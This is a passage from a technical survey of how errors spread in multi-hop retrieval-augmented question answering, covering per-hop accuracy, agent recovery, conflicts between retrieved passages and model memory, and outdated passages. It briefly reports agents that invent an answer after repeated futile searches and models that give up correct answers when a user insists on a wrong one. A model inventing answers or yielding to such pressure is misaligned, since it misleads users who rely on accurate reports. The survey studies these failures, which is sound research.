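Search hurts when these figures fall below the model's closed-book accuracy. A model that correctly answers 60% of a set of three-hop questions without search loses about 9 points if it relies entirely on search and never corrects an error. It gains 13 points if it corrects half of its errors, and breaks even if it corrects about 22% of them. With the same closed-book accuracy on two-hop questions, it would gain 4 points from search without correcting any errors.

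Few of the models tested on these benchmarks can answer close to 60% of the questions without search. The 7B model in the Search-R1 comparison answered only 3.1% of MuSiQue's questions correctly without search, and a three-hop chain can beat that with a per-hop accuracy p as low as 0.32. On MuSiQue, then, spreading errors mostly limit how much a model gains from search. A net loss is more likely when a strong model searches for facts it could have answered correctly without search.

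### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that every hop has the same chance of success, regardless of the question or the outcome of other hops. In practice, some questions are easy throughout and others are hard throughout. Suppose a system gets every hop right on half the questions and has p = 0.6 at each hop on the other half. Its average is still 0.8, but it completes three hops on 61% of the questions, instead of the 51% the formula gives. Multiplying averages therefore gives too low a figure when hops in the same question tend to be easy or hard together. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly argues that the usual calculation of how errors accumulate across the words a model generates is accurate only if the errors are independent.

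A model's earlier mistakes, still present in its context, can also lead it to make more, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. A manual analysis found that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, resembled this pattern, though judging which steps were correct was partly subjective. Self-conditioning lowers r because it makes recovery less likely, but it doesn't change pᵏ, the probability of a chain with no errors.

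Some questions can be answered without every hop. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B the passages that come with each MuSiQue question, then removed the passage for the first hop. Each cell below shows accuracy before and after the removal, for questions whose first hop the model could not answer from memory.

| Method | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
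|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 26.0 → 20.8 | 28.6 → 29.1 | 29.7 → 28.8 |
| Chain of thought | 40.3 → 14.8 | 38.5 → 27.1 | 24.3 → 24.3 |
| Trained on MuSiQue | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.7 → 54.4 | 56.2 → 57.2 |

Without the first passage, the model that reasoned step by step and the one trained on the benchmark did much worse on two-hop questions, but almost no worse on four-hop questions. They could apparently pick the answer out of the remaining passages without following the whole chain, a shortcut of the kind MuSiQue was designed to prevent. A search agent has less chance to do this because it must first find the passage with the answer, and searching for the wrong entity leads it to other passages.

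### Missing facts at later hops

Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, measured how often a system has the fact it needs at each hop. GPT-4.1-mini worked through 2,417 MuSiQue questions in the style of Self-Ask. At each hop, BM25 returned three passages from a collection of about 507,000, and passages from earlier hops stayed in the context. A judge model then assessed whether the passages collected so far were enough to answer each of the benchmark's sub-questions.

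The last column of the table shows what the chain model predicts if every hop succeeds 68.5% of the time and the system never recovers from a miss. These figures are not from the study.

| Hop | Number checked | Fact present | Chain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,417 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 2,417 | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 1,165 | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| 4 | 405 | 18.5% | 22.0% |

The prediction is close, but that doesn't prove early misses caused the later ones. Later hops may be harder in themselves, and only the longest questions have a fourth hop. A better test would compare second hops that follow a successful first hop with those that follow a failed one.

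The system sometimes answered correctly even when a hop lacked its fact. Mo and colleagues trained a small classifier to flag such hops, and its labels matched the judge's about 79% of the time. The system answered 68.7% of questions correctly when the classifier flagged no hops, 52.9% when it flagged one, 44.9% when it flagged two and 8.5% when it flagged four. Some of the correct answers with flagged hops must be cases where the classifier flagged a hop by mistake. In the rest, the system probably relied on memory or on shortcuts like those Huang and colleagues found.

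### Missing passages and missing facts

A fact can be missing because the system never retrieved the gold passage, or because the gold passage doesn't state the fact clearly enough. Mo and colleagues call the second case an extraction failure. In their main result, extraction failures occur at 27.3% of hops, where they count a gold passage as retrieved if it is anywhere in the set accumulated over the hops. Another count in the same paper gives about 9%, because it includes a gold passage only if the search at that hop returned it.

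| Outcome | Gold passage in the accumulated set | Gold passage returned at that hop |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage missing | 1,962 (30.7%) | 3,129 (48.9%) |
| Gold passage present, fact missing | 1,749 (27.3%) | 598 (9.3%) |
| Gold passage and fact present | 2,690 (42.0%) | 2,677 (41.8%) |

The looser count adds about 1,160 hops with a gold passage, but the judge found the fact in only 13 of them. When a hop's own search returned the gold passage, the judge found the fact 82% of the time. A passage shouldn't become so much less informative because a different search returned it. This gap may arise because the looser count includes passages the judge did not see, such as ones the system found at a later hop.

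Another check by Mo and colleagues counts against that explanation. For each extraction failure, they searched every passage in the collection that contained the answer, and in 97.7% of cases they found none that stated the needed fact. That is odd too, since a gold passage should contain the fact. The judge was also somewhat strict. Its labels differed from those of human annotators on 16 of 200 examples, and in 12 of those the annotators considered the passages sufficient.

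The 9% figure is safer to use. Under this stricter count, extraction failures account for 598 of the 3,259 hops without the needed fact, or 18%, while the paper's headline finding is that they make up nearly half of all deficient hops.

The stricter rate stays at about 9% at every depth, so the decline from the first hop to the fourth comes from passages the system failed to retrieve. One would expect this if the system often reached later hops without the right entity to search for. Accuracy was almost the same with the dense retriever Contriever (51.2%) as with BM25 (51.9%).

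A system can retrieve every passage it needs and still answer incorrectly. *PRISM* (2025) reports that its system had retrieved all the gold passages for about 53% of the questions it got wrong on MuSiQue and 37% of those on HotpotQA. Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been correct but worded differently from the reference answer, because the analysis used exact match.

### Searching again at a failed hop

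Mo and colleagues tried two ways of repairing a hop. In the first, called augmentation, the system rephrased the sub-question and added three more passages to its context. In the second, it retrieved 20 passages, had another model rerank them and kept the best three. The system did this either at every hop or only at the hops the classifier flagged. These are the accuracies on MuSiQue with BM25.

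| Repair | None | Flagged hops only | Every hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and retrieve more | 51.9% | 55.6% | 54.6% |
| Retrieve 20 and rerank | 51.8% | 60.3% | 60.9% |

Reranking at flagged hops raised accuracy by 8.5 points, compared with 3.7 points for retrieving more passages. When the gold passage had been missing, reranking raised accuracy by 25.3 points and extra retrieval by 8.6. Accuracy on extraction failures hardly changed with either repair.

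Retrieving more passages can also do harm. On three-hop questions, doing so at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while doing so only at flagged hops raised it by 2.1 points. Mo and colleagues suggest that unnecessary passages at one hop mislead the model at later hops. However, the loss is only about 16 of 760 questions, and their significance tests cover only the repairs at flagged hops. Reranking may be safer because it replaces weak passages instead of adding to them.

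On HotpotQA, extra retrieval raised accuracy from 48.1% to 53.2% when used at flagged hops and to 57.1% when used at every hop, perhaps because unnecessary passages have fewer chances to mislead the system in a two-hop chain. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the system already scored 78.8%, and neither repair helped noticeably.

### Entities dropped from sub-questions

A system can get the first hop right and still fail at the second because it doesn't use the first answer in its next query. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this problem "lost-in-retrieval" in *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering*. It arises when a model writes all its sub-questions before it knows any of the answers.

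One question from MuSiQue asks in which region of S-Fone's country John Phan was born. The system correctly found that Phan was born in Da Nang, Vietnam. Its second sub-question asked "In which region of S-Fone is this place located?" The only name in that query is S-Fone, a Vietnamese mobile operator, so the retriever returned a passage about the company. The passage said that S-Fone was founded in Ho Chi Minh City, and the system gave that as its answer. When "Da Nang" replaced "this place" in the query, the search found a passage about the South Central Coast, the correct region.

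Zhu and colleagues measured the problem by top-two recall, the share of the needed text found in the top two results.

| Query | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-question | 55.5% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| Second sub-question, as first written | 40.9% | 49.9% | 49.2% |
| Second sub-question, with the entity filled in | 58.8% | 54.3% | 61.8% |

Recall fell by a reported average of 18.29% from the first sub-question to the second. This appears to be a relative figure, since the gaps in the table range from 5.5 to 14.6 points. Filling in the entity restored recall completely on MuSiQue and HotpotQA and partly on 2WikiMultihopQA.

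The rewriting step in Zhu and colleagues' system also improved the answers. When they turned it off, F1 fell from 50.5 to 38.2 on MuSiQue, but only from 62.6 to 59.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Rewriting matters less on the second dataset because many of its questions, such as comparisons, split into sub-questions that can be answered independently.

Rewriting the query relies on the earlier answer being right. In the opera house example, it would replace "the architect" with "Henrik Dahl", so the search would target the wrong person more precisely. Filling in entities therefore makes queries less vague but doesn't stop errors from spreading.

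The entity can also disappear after a successful search. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) describes a question about the catalogue number of a nursery rhyme. The system searched for the right rhyme, but the retrieved sentences all began "It has a Roud Folk Song Index number of" and did not name the rhyme. The reader chose the wrong number. When the system put the name of each passage's subject in front of the sentence, the reader chose the right one.

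### How often agents recover

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of how often agents recover from an error. It covers 2,790 runs in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on difficult research questions. Experts marked the steps in each run where the agent relied on a wrong or unsupported claim. They found at least one such error in 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones.

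In total, 1,890 runs contained an error. Together with the two percentages, this implies that about 27% of them still ended in a correct answer. That figure only approximates r in the chain model, because one run can contain several errors and an agent can be right by luck. The experts also left out mistakes that the agent had corrected, so the true recovery rate is probably higher.

The searches themselves rarely went wrong. The experts marked 2.9% of retrieval steps as errors, compared with 60.5% of the steps in which an agent chose between candidates or settled on an answer. In the opera house example, too, the first search returned a true passage, but the agent wrongly decided that Dahl was the architect.

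In one failed run, the agent stuck with an early wrong choice despite contrary evidence. The question asked for the combined points in a snooker match, described by the players' scoring, the year the loser turned professional and details about the referee. The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking all the clues. It then found the year Zhao Xintong turned professional and decided that it fit the clue about the loser, although Zhao had won the final. It also spent several steps researching that final's referee when it should have been looking for a different match.

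Agents may recover more easily from a search that returns nothing useful, because they can see that it failed. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), agents answered questions about 800 PDFs. Gemini 3 Pro got about 12% right when limited to one step and 82% with a larger budget. People using the same search engine got about 50% right with their first query and also reached 82% in the end. Not all of the model's improvement is recovery, because some questions require several searches anyway. Only about a sixth of the benchmark is multi-hop.

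The same study found that agents often responded to a failed search by only slightly rewording the query. Models that changed their queries more between searches tended to be more accurate, though stronger models may be better at both. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes an agent that pursued the wrong television network and repeated the same futile search four times before inventing an answer, while a system trained with feedback on each step changed course.

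### Correcting an earlier answer

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested whether models recover from a known error placed in the conversation. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 multi-hop questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each model, they selected questions it had answered wrongly closed-book, then presented the wrong answer as something the model had already said. This error concerns the final answer and comes from the model's memory, so it only approximates a wrong entity taken from a passage at an earlier hop.

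In the first experiment, the models could not search but received up to 3,000 words from relevant documents, including a passage with the correct answer. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the conversation also included the wrong answer. In one version, the model had stated the wrong answer confidently, and in the other, a user insisted on it and asked the model to confirm it.

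| Model | Questions | Model's own confident answer | User insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 523 | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 493 | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 542 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 285 | 0.0 | −3.5 |

Three of the models almost always ignored their own earlier error when the correct answer was in their input. Nemotron did so less often, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2% as it lost 102 correct answers and gained 18. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, gpt-oss abstained more often than it agreed.

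The models were much more likely to repeat the error when the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer. Across the four models, 82% of the definite answers in this case repeated the error the model had stated confidently earlier in the conversation. Gemma abstained on 383 of these questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer, but it gave the wrong answer on 160 of them when the confident error was added. An agent that has followed the wrong entity is probably even more likely to keep its mistake, since its later passages seem to support it.

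Pagadala and colleagues let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for up to 20 rounds. Each search listed titles and short previews, and the agent had to open a page to read more. The researchers compared searches returning five results with searches returning 20, using 100 questions with a tentative wrong answer in the conversation. The longer lists raised recall of the gold documents by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0), so a useful gain in accuracy is still possible. The agents opened the gold pages no more often with the longer lists, which may explain why the better recall made so little difference.

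Putting a gold page at the top of the first list raised accuracy by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 for Nemotron, though Nemotron's interval included zero. The agents still opened a page with the decisive evidence in fewer than half of the runs. This experiment used only 25 or 26 questions per model.

Placing the decisive passage directly in the agent's context helped much more. Compared with an uninformative passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Qwen3.5 also searched about half as often once it had the passage.

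Nemotron often kept searching even when the decisive passage was already in its context. In 19 of 51 runs, it used all 20 rounds and then returned no answer, even when asked for one. It answered correctly in 21 of the 51, or 25 counting answers that the scoring program rejected because they were in bold type. In a separate test with the same questions and passages but no search tool, it was right 89% of the time.

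## When a passage contradicts what the model remembers

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a retrieved passage and the model's memory, or between two passages. When a passage conflicts with its memory, a model can make two opposite errors. It can follow a wrong passage over a correct memory. This error, a harmful flip, raises h, the share of right answers that search overturns. The model can also keep a wrong memory despite a correct passage, which lowers g, the share of wrong answers that search corrects.

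A model can easily avoid one of two errors, ignoring a correct passage or accepting a false one, if it doesn't have to avoid the other. For example, a model that always follows the passage never ignores a correct one, but it also accepts every false one. A test that covers only one of these errors therefore can't show whether a model can choose correctly between the passage and its memory.

### When to follow the passage

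Suppose a model's remembered answer has a 0.8 chance of being right, the passage has a 0.7 chance, and their errors are independent. Then both could be right, only the remembered answer could be right, only the passage could be right, or both could be wrong.

| | Passage right | Passage wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory right | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Memory wrong | 0.14 | 0.06 |

If the question has only one right answer, the memory and the passage can't both be right when they conflict. The probability that only the memory is right is 0.24, and the probability that only the passage is right is 0.14, so the model should keep its remembered answer, but with much less confidence than before. If two wrong answers never match, the memory is right in 55% of conflicts (0.24 out of 0.44), the passage in 32% and neither in 14%.

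In general, with m for the memory's chance of being right and p for the passage's, the model should follow the passage if

p(1 − m) > m(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > m. The figures 0.24 and 0.14 depend on independence, but the rule doesn't. The chance that only the passage is right is p minus the chance that both are right, and the chance that only the memory is right is m minus the same amount. Whichever source is likelier to be right overall is therefore also likelier to be right when they disagree.

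But m and p have to describe the question at hand, and a model can rarely estimate either. The obvious estimate of m is the probability the model assigns to the words of its closed-book answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) reports this probability for GPT-4o on six kinds of question. It averaged 85% on questions about people's names, where only 44.5% of the answers were right, and 50% on questions about Olympic records, where 63% were right. The same probability can therefore correspond to very different accuracy on different topics.

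Estimating p is harder still. A model usually gets only a few paragraphs, sometimes without a date, and has no record of how often their source has been wrong. The probability the model assigns to an answer after reading the passage is a poor substitute for p, because a false passage that plainly names a city can make the model assign that city a high probability.

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested rules that use the model's own confidence estimates to choose between its remembered answer and a passage's answer. Noise in the estimates limited how well the rules worked. GPT-4o did better when it reasoned about both answers itself, but the smaller Llama 3 8B did better with fixed rules.

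### The experiments that established the effect

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by replacing the answer in a gold passage with another entity of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States entered the First World War by declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They trained reader models on either Natural Questions or NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, and examined only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. Models trained on Natural Questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and those trained on NewsQA up to 75%.

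Longpre and colleagues counted "Germany" as a failure because they wanted readers to follow updated documents. But Germany is the true answer, so the same result could count as resistance to a false passage. The experiment shows which source a reader relies on, and this depended on training. Readers trained with passages that were less relevant ignored the altered ones more often. After training that included altered passages, readers almost never gave the original answer.

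Replacing a name in a passage can leave clues that something is wrong. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a passage that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. They first recorded each model's closed-book answer and had the model write a passage supporting it. They then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting a different answer. One such passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace.

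The table shows how often two models kept their remembered answer on PopQA, leaving out cases in which they chose "uncertain".

| Passages supporting memory | Passages contradicting it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

The models nearly always abandoned their remembered answer when every passage contradicted it. A single supporting passage made them much more likely to keep it, and GPT-4 kept it about half the time even when more passages contradicted it than supported it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It can preserve wrong memories as well as correct ones, and the experiment included both.

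*ClashEval* measured separately how often models follow a wrong passage and how often they keep a wrong memory. It has 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contains the answer. Wu and colleagues altered the answers in the passages by varying amounts. When GPT-4o's memory was right and the passage was wrong, it gave the passage's answer 60.8% of the time. When only the passage was right, it kept its wrong answer 4.1% of the time. Claude Opus followed the wrong passage about half as often (31.3%) and kept its own wrong answer at about the same rate as GPT-4o.

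The models were less likely to accept a value that was far from the truth. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory; the correct answer was 30 mg. It accepted a passage that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg. This gives some protection against absurd errors, but plausible errors are probably more common in real documents.

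Adding four more passages on similar subjects also reduced how often GPT-4o followed the wrong passage, from 58.2% of cases to 38.3%. The extra text did more harm to Claude Opus. When the passage was right and the model's remembered answer was wrong, Claude Opus gave the passage's answer 90.1% of the time with one passage and 77.8% with five.

Wu and colleagues also tried a version of the decision rule. For each question, they ranked the probability of GPT-4o's closed-book answer among its other closed-book answers, and the probability of its answer after reading among its other answers after reading, then kept the answer with the higher rank. This raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. When the model's memory was correct and the passage was wrong, it followed the passage about 21% of the time, down from 61%. When its memory was wrong and the passage was correct, it kept its remembered answer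 17% of the time, up from 4%. The published rates are half as large because the paper divides each error count by the total of both kinds of case.

That gain depends on how often the passages are wrong. *ClashEval* gives equal weight to conflicts where the passage is wrong and conflicts where the model is wrong. By these figures, the correction helps only if the passage is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts, so it could do more harm than good with a reliable collection.

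### What changed in newer models

Newer models still almost always follow a lone passage, but some can now ignore it when instructed to. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" before each of 450 PopQA questions. On 100 questions, the prompt also included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

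| Model | No instruction | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 50.6% |

The models also gave false answers to questions they had answered correctly from memory. In a version of the test that reminded each model of its closed-book answer, GPT-5.5 still switched to the false answer on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly, and Claude did on 93%. Both switched less often, about 85% of the time overall, when their own answer appeared as an earlier turn in the conversation.

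However, a bare sentence at the start of a prompt isn't much like a search result, and a model might treat it as something the user wants it to assume. Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge also doesn't resolve conflicts in general, because the model will presumably reject correct passages along with false ones.

Telling a model to use only its own knowledge works less well when the passage contradicting it is plausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used questions with more than one defensible answer, such as what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Under this instruction, they counted a response as correct if it matched the answer the model consistently gave from memory. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible contrary claim (such as a dance party on Phobos) and 33.7% when the contrary claim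 was plausible.

GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error of relying too much on its memory. When told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage was implausible and contradicted its memory than if the passage matched it. The same model can therefore rely too much on the passage in one task and too little in another, and newer models haven't simply replaced one error with the other.

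Models seem to resist a contradicting passage most when it concerns a fact that changes over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact changes or is disputed predicts resistance to a passage better than the fact's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect with a rougher measure, how often Wikidata editors revised the entry, but his questions were mostly about stable facts such as who directed a film. If the pattern holds, models resist new information most when what they remember is most likely to be out of date.

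### Facts that changed after training

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested seven model configurations on 225 facts that changed after the latest training cutoff the developers reported. The facts covered drug labels, company finances, athletes' clubs, deaths, company officers and chemical safety. From memory, a model could give only the outdated value of each fact, unless it guessed the current one.

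One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which the researchers first tested with its own web search. In one case, they asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none and answered that he was, citing an old article on the company's site.

In the main experiment, Luna and the six open-weight configurations received the same ten search results for each fact. The page with the current value was always among them, so a model that gave the outdated value could have found the right one. The models saw titles and short snippets and could open the pages.

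Search raised every configuration's accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points. The configurations judged 46% to 58% of claims correctly without search, about what guessing would achieve, and 77% to 94% with it. These figures exclude cases in which the model said it could not verify the claim.

The remaining errors were more common when a model answered from the snippets alone. A citation is unfaithful here if its page contradicts the answer.

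| What the model did | Outdated answers | Unfaithful citations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite one it had opened | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The gap was much larger for athletes' clubs. Open-weight models gave the old club in 20.2% of cases when they opened no page, and in 2.1% when they cited a page they had opened.

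These comparisons don't prove that opening a page prevents errors, because they combine different models and questions. Qwen3-8B opened no page in 76% of cases and was the least accurate model. But Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b both answered about 92% of open questions correctly, although Gemma opened no page in 65% of cases and gpt-oss-120b in only 3%. Some questions were also harder for every model. On prompts where Luna gave an outdated answer with its own search, the models in the main experiment did so 13% of the time, compared with 5% on the other prompts.

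A more direct test used 50 claims, each stating that an athlete still played for a former club. The models either had no evidence, had to search, or received the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how often they accepted the outdated claims. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
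| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Supplying the page almost eliminated the error in two of the models. It also removed the competing search results, so the improvement may come partly from having less misleading text. For 33 of the 47 sports facts in the main analysis, at least one snippet contained the old club. An outdated answer after a search could therefore come from the snippets or from the model's memory, and the study's overall error rates don't distinguish between the two.

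Qwen3-8B accepted only one outdated claim without evidence but 16 with search. The transfers happened after its training, so it must have rejected the other claims by luck or caution, or declined to judge them. Search then returned text that seemed to confirm the old club. Even when given the right page, the model accepted eight claims.

Walters and colleagues also tried repeating the question after each page a model opened, in case the retrieved text had obscured it. They tested this on 157 failures from a task that asked models to find one outdated line on a fact sheet. Repeating the question corrected 41 of them (26%), though some of these might have come out right on a second attempt anyway.

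### How the old answer wins

Walters and colleagues examined a model's layers to see what happens inside it when it is given the right page but still produces the old answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last one determines the next word. The logit lens treats an earlier layer's output as if it came from the last layer, which gives a provisional score for each possible next word.

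Each prompt in this test began with a short fact sheet that included the athlete's old club. It ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "Anthony Gordon plays for", which the model had to complete with the current club. One version also included the current Wikipedia page. With the page, Qwen3-8B changed its answer from Newcastle United to Barcelona, but gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle.

When Qwen3-8B answered correctly, the new club took the lead in the upper layers and kept it. When it failed, the new club led at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. The same reversal occurred in gpt-oss-20b. When Gemma 4 31B failed, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

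The next table shows how much adding the page changed each club's score, averaged over the upper third of the layers. Scores can be compared only within a model.

| Model | Final answer | Facts | New club | Old club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | New club | 62 | +19.0 | −21.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Old club | 9 | +5.7 | −0.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New club | 23 | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Old club | 34 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
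| Qwen3-8B | New club | 40 | +9.5 | −7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Old club | 13 | +3.4 | −2.4 |

Even in the failures, the page raised the new club's score, so the model had not ignored it. But the increase was smaller than in the successes, and the old club's score fell less. In Gemma's failures, the old club's score barely fell.

Walters and colleagues describe how the scores change from layer to layer, but they did not alter anything inside the models to see whether the answer would change, so their analysis is not causal. A causal test could copy the internal state from a successful run into a failed one. The prompt also named the old club, so the club's score may reflect the prompt as much as the model's memory. The readings are imperfect too, since they matched the model's actual answer only about 85% of the time near the last layer.

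### Conflicts at an intermediate hop

In all of these experiments, the passage contradicts the model's memory of the final answer. In a multi-hop search, a passage can also contradict the model's memory of the bridge entity, and that conflict affects what the system reads next. No study described here has compared the two kinds of conflict, so what follows about search is an inference from how search agents work.

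In the earlier question about the birthplace of the Varnholt Opera House's architect, suppose the model correctly remembers that Marta Lindqvist designed the building. If a passage wrongly gives her birthplace as Gothenburg, it conflicts with the model's memory over the final answer. The model has two candidate cities for the same person, and another search for her birthplace could settle which is correct.

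If a passage instead wrongly names Henrik Dahl as the architect and the model accepts it, the search leads to Malmö, as in the earlier example. The model may even have learned in training that Dahl comes from Malmö, which would leave no sign of a conflict between its memory and the passages.

A model can also make the opposite error. If it wrongly remembers Dahl as the architect and ignores a passage naming Lindqvist, it will search for the wrong person. *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (2024) found similar behavior in a test without search. The experimenters put a false fact in the context. In every case where the model still gave the original answer, it had introduced the true fact from memory and reasoned from it. The model's memory was correct in these cases, but a model would do the same with an outdated memory.

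A conflict over a bridge entity can also be harmless. If Dahl and Lindqvist were both born in Uppsala, confusing them would not change the answer. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how often the model chooses the wrong entity and how often that entity leads to a different answer.

Existing multi-hop tests come close to measuring this. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds conflicting passages to HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, but these change the final answer and leave the bridge entity unchanged. *CRiT-QA* (2026) keeps the original questions but replaces every fact in the chain, so it can't isolate the effect of a conflict at the first hop. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) gave models correct facts that contradicted their memory in the middle of multi-step problems. The facts often helped only a little and sometimes made performance worse, because the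 models both failed to take them in and reasoned badly from them. Those models had no search tool, so a mistake about one fact could not change which passages they read next.

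## Outdated passages

An outdated passage was correct when written but is no longer true when the question is asked, so it can contradict a model's correct memory. The time during which a passage is true is its validity period.

Suppose Ingrid Holm directed the fictional Varnholt Opera House from 2015 to 2023, Paul Brandt then succeeded her, and someone asks in 2026 who directs it.

| Passage | Written | Status in 2026 |
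|---|---|---|
| Ingrid Holm directs the opera house. | 2019 | Outdated |
| Karin Falk directs the opera house. | 2025 | False, and never true |
| The opera house seats 1,400 people. | 2025 | True but irrelevant |
| Paul Brandt directs the opera house. | 2023 | Old but still true |

The false passage is newer than the one with the right answer, so a system can't always trust the newest text. Whether a passage goes out of date also depends on its wording. A sentence saying that Holm was director from 2015 to 2023 contains the old name but stays true. The first passage is also the right one to use for a question about who ran the house in 2019.

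A passage's date does not establish when its content starts or stops being valid. de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, explains this for legislation, where a law may take effect months after publication or apply retroactively. Database designers therefore distinguish valid time, when a statement holds, from transaction time, when someone recorded it. The end of the validity period is harder to find than the start, because the event that ends it usually appears in a different document. For example, an amending law typically gives only the new wording, and the text of the old law stays as it was.

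### Why similarity ranking can't tell old from new

The passages about Holm and Brandt differ only in a name that the question doesn't contain. They have the same length and share the same words with the question, so BM25 gives them the same score. A dense retriever gives them slightly different scores, but nothing makes the current passage score higher. The retriever's vectors come from encoders such as BERT, and according to *TEMPS* (2026), the training of these encoders doesn't teach them to distinguish between times.

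Similarity is also a poor guide for catching the change earlier, by checking whether a new passage contradicts a stored one as it enters the collection. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) measured the cosine similarity of sentence pairs, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A fact and a version with a changed value averaged 0.81, while a fact and a rewording of it averaged 0.80. Changing a port number from 8000 to 8080 alters less of a sentence than rephrasing it does. The sample was small, with 22 changed facts and 32 rewordings, and Yadav's company makes memory software that uses a different method. Yadav also reports that similarity separates the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The two averages are more direct evidence, because the detailed results show that the AUROC compares rewordings with all other pairs, including unrelated ones.

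### The HoH benchmark

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test of outdated passages from monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. They used a diff algorithm to compare two versions of each article and extract pairs of old and new sentences. Many edits only improve the style, so they removed the obvious ones with rules and trained a small language model to recognize changes of fact, which it did with 96.8% accuracy. A larger model then turned each change of fact into a question with a current and an outdated answer. The benchmark has 96,124 questions, and its collection holds both old and new versions of the articles.

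The old versions were as easy to find as the new ones. With ordinary BM25 ranking, the top five results included a current passage for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. Lowering the scores of older documents cut the outdated share to 49.5%, but also cut the current share to 70.2%. Embedding models and a reranker found more current passages than this and slightly more outdated ones.

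Ouyang and colleagues tested reader models by scoring each answer +1 if it was right, 0 if the model said it was unsure and −1 if it was wrong, so a model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. The prompt included today's date and the date each document was last changed, and told the model to prefer the most current information.

The table compares two sets of three passages. The first contains a current passage and two distractors. In the second, an outdated passage replaces one distractor.

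| Model | Right answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 → 81.1 | 4.3 → 14.1 | 88.7 → 67.0 |
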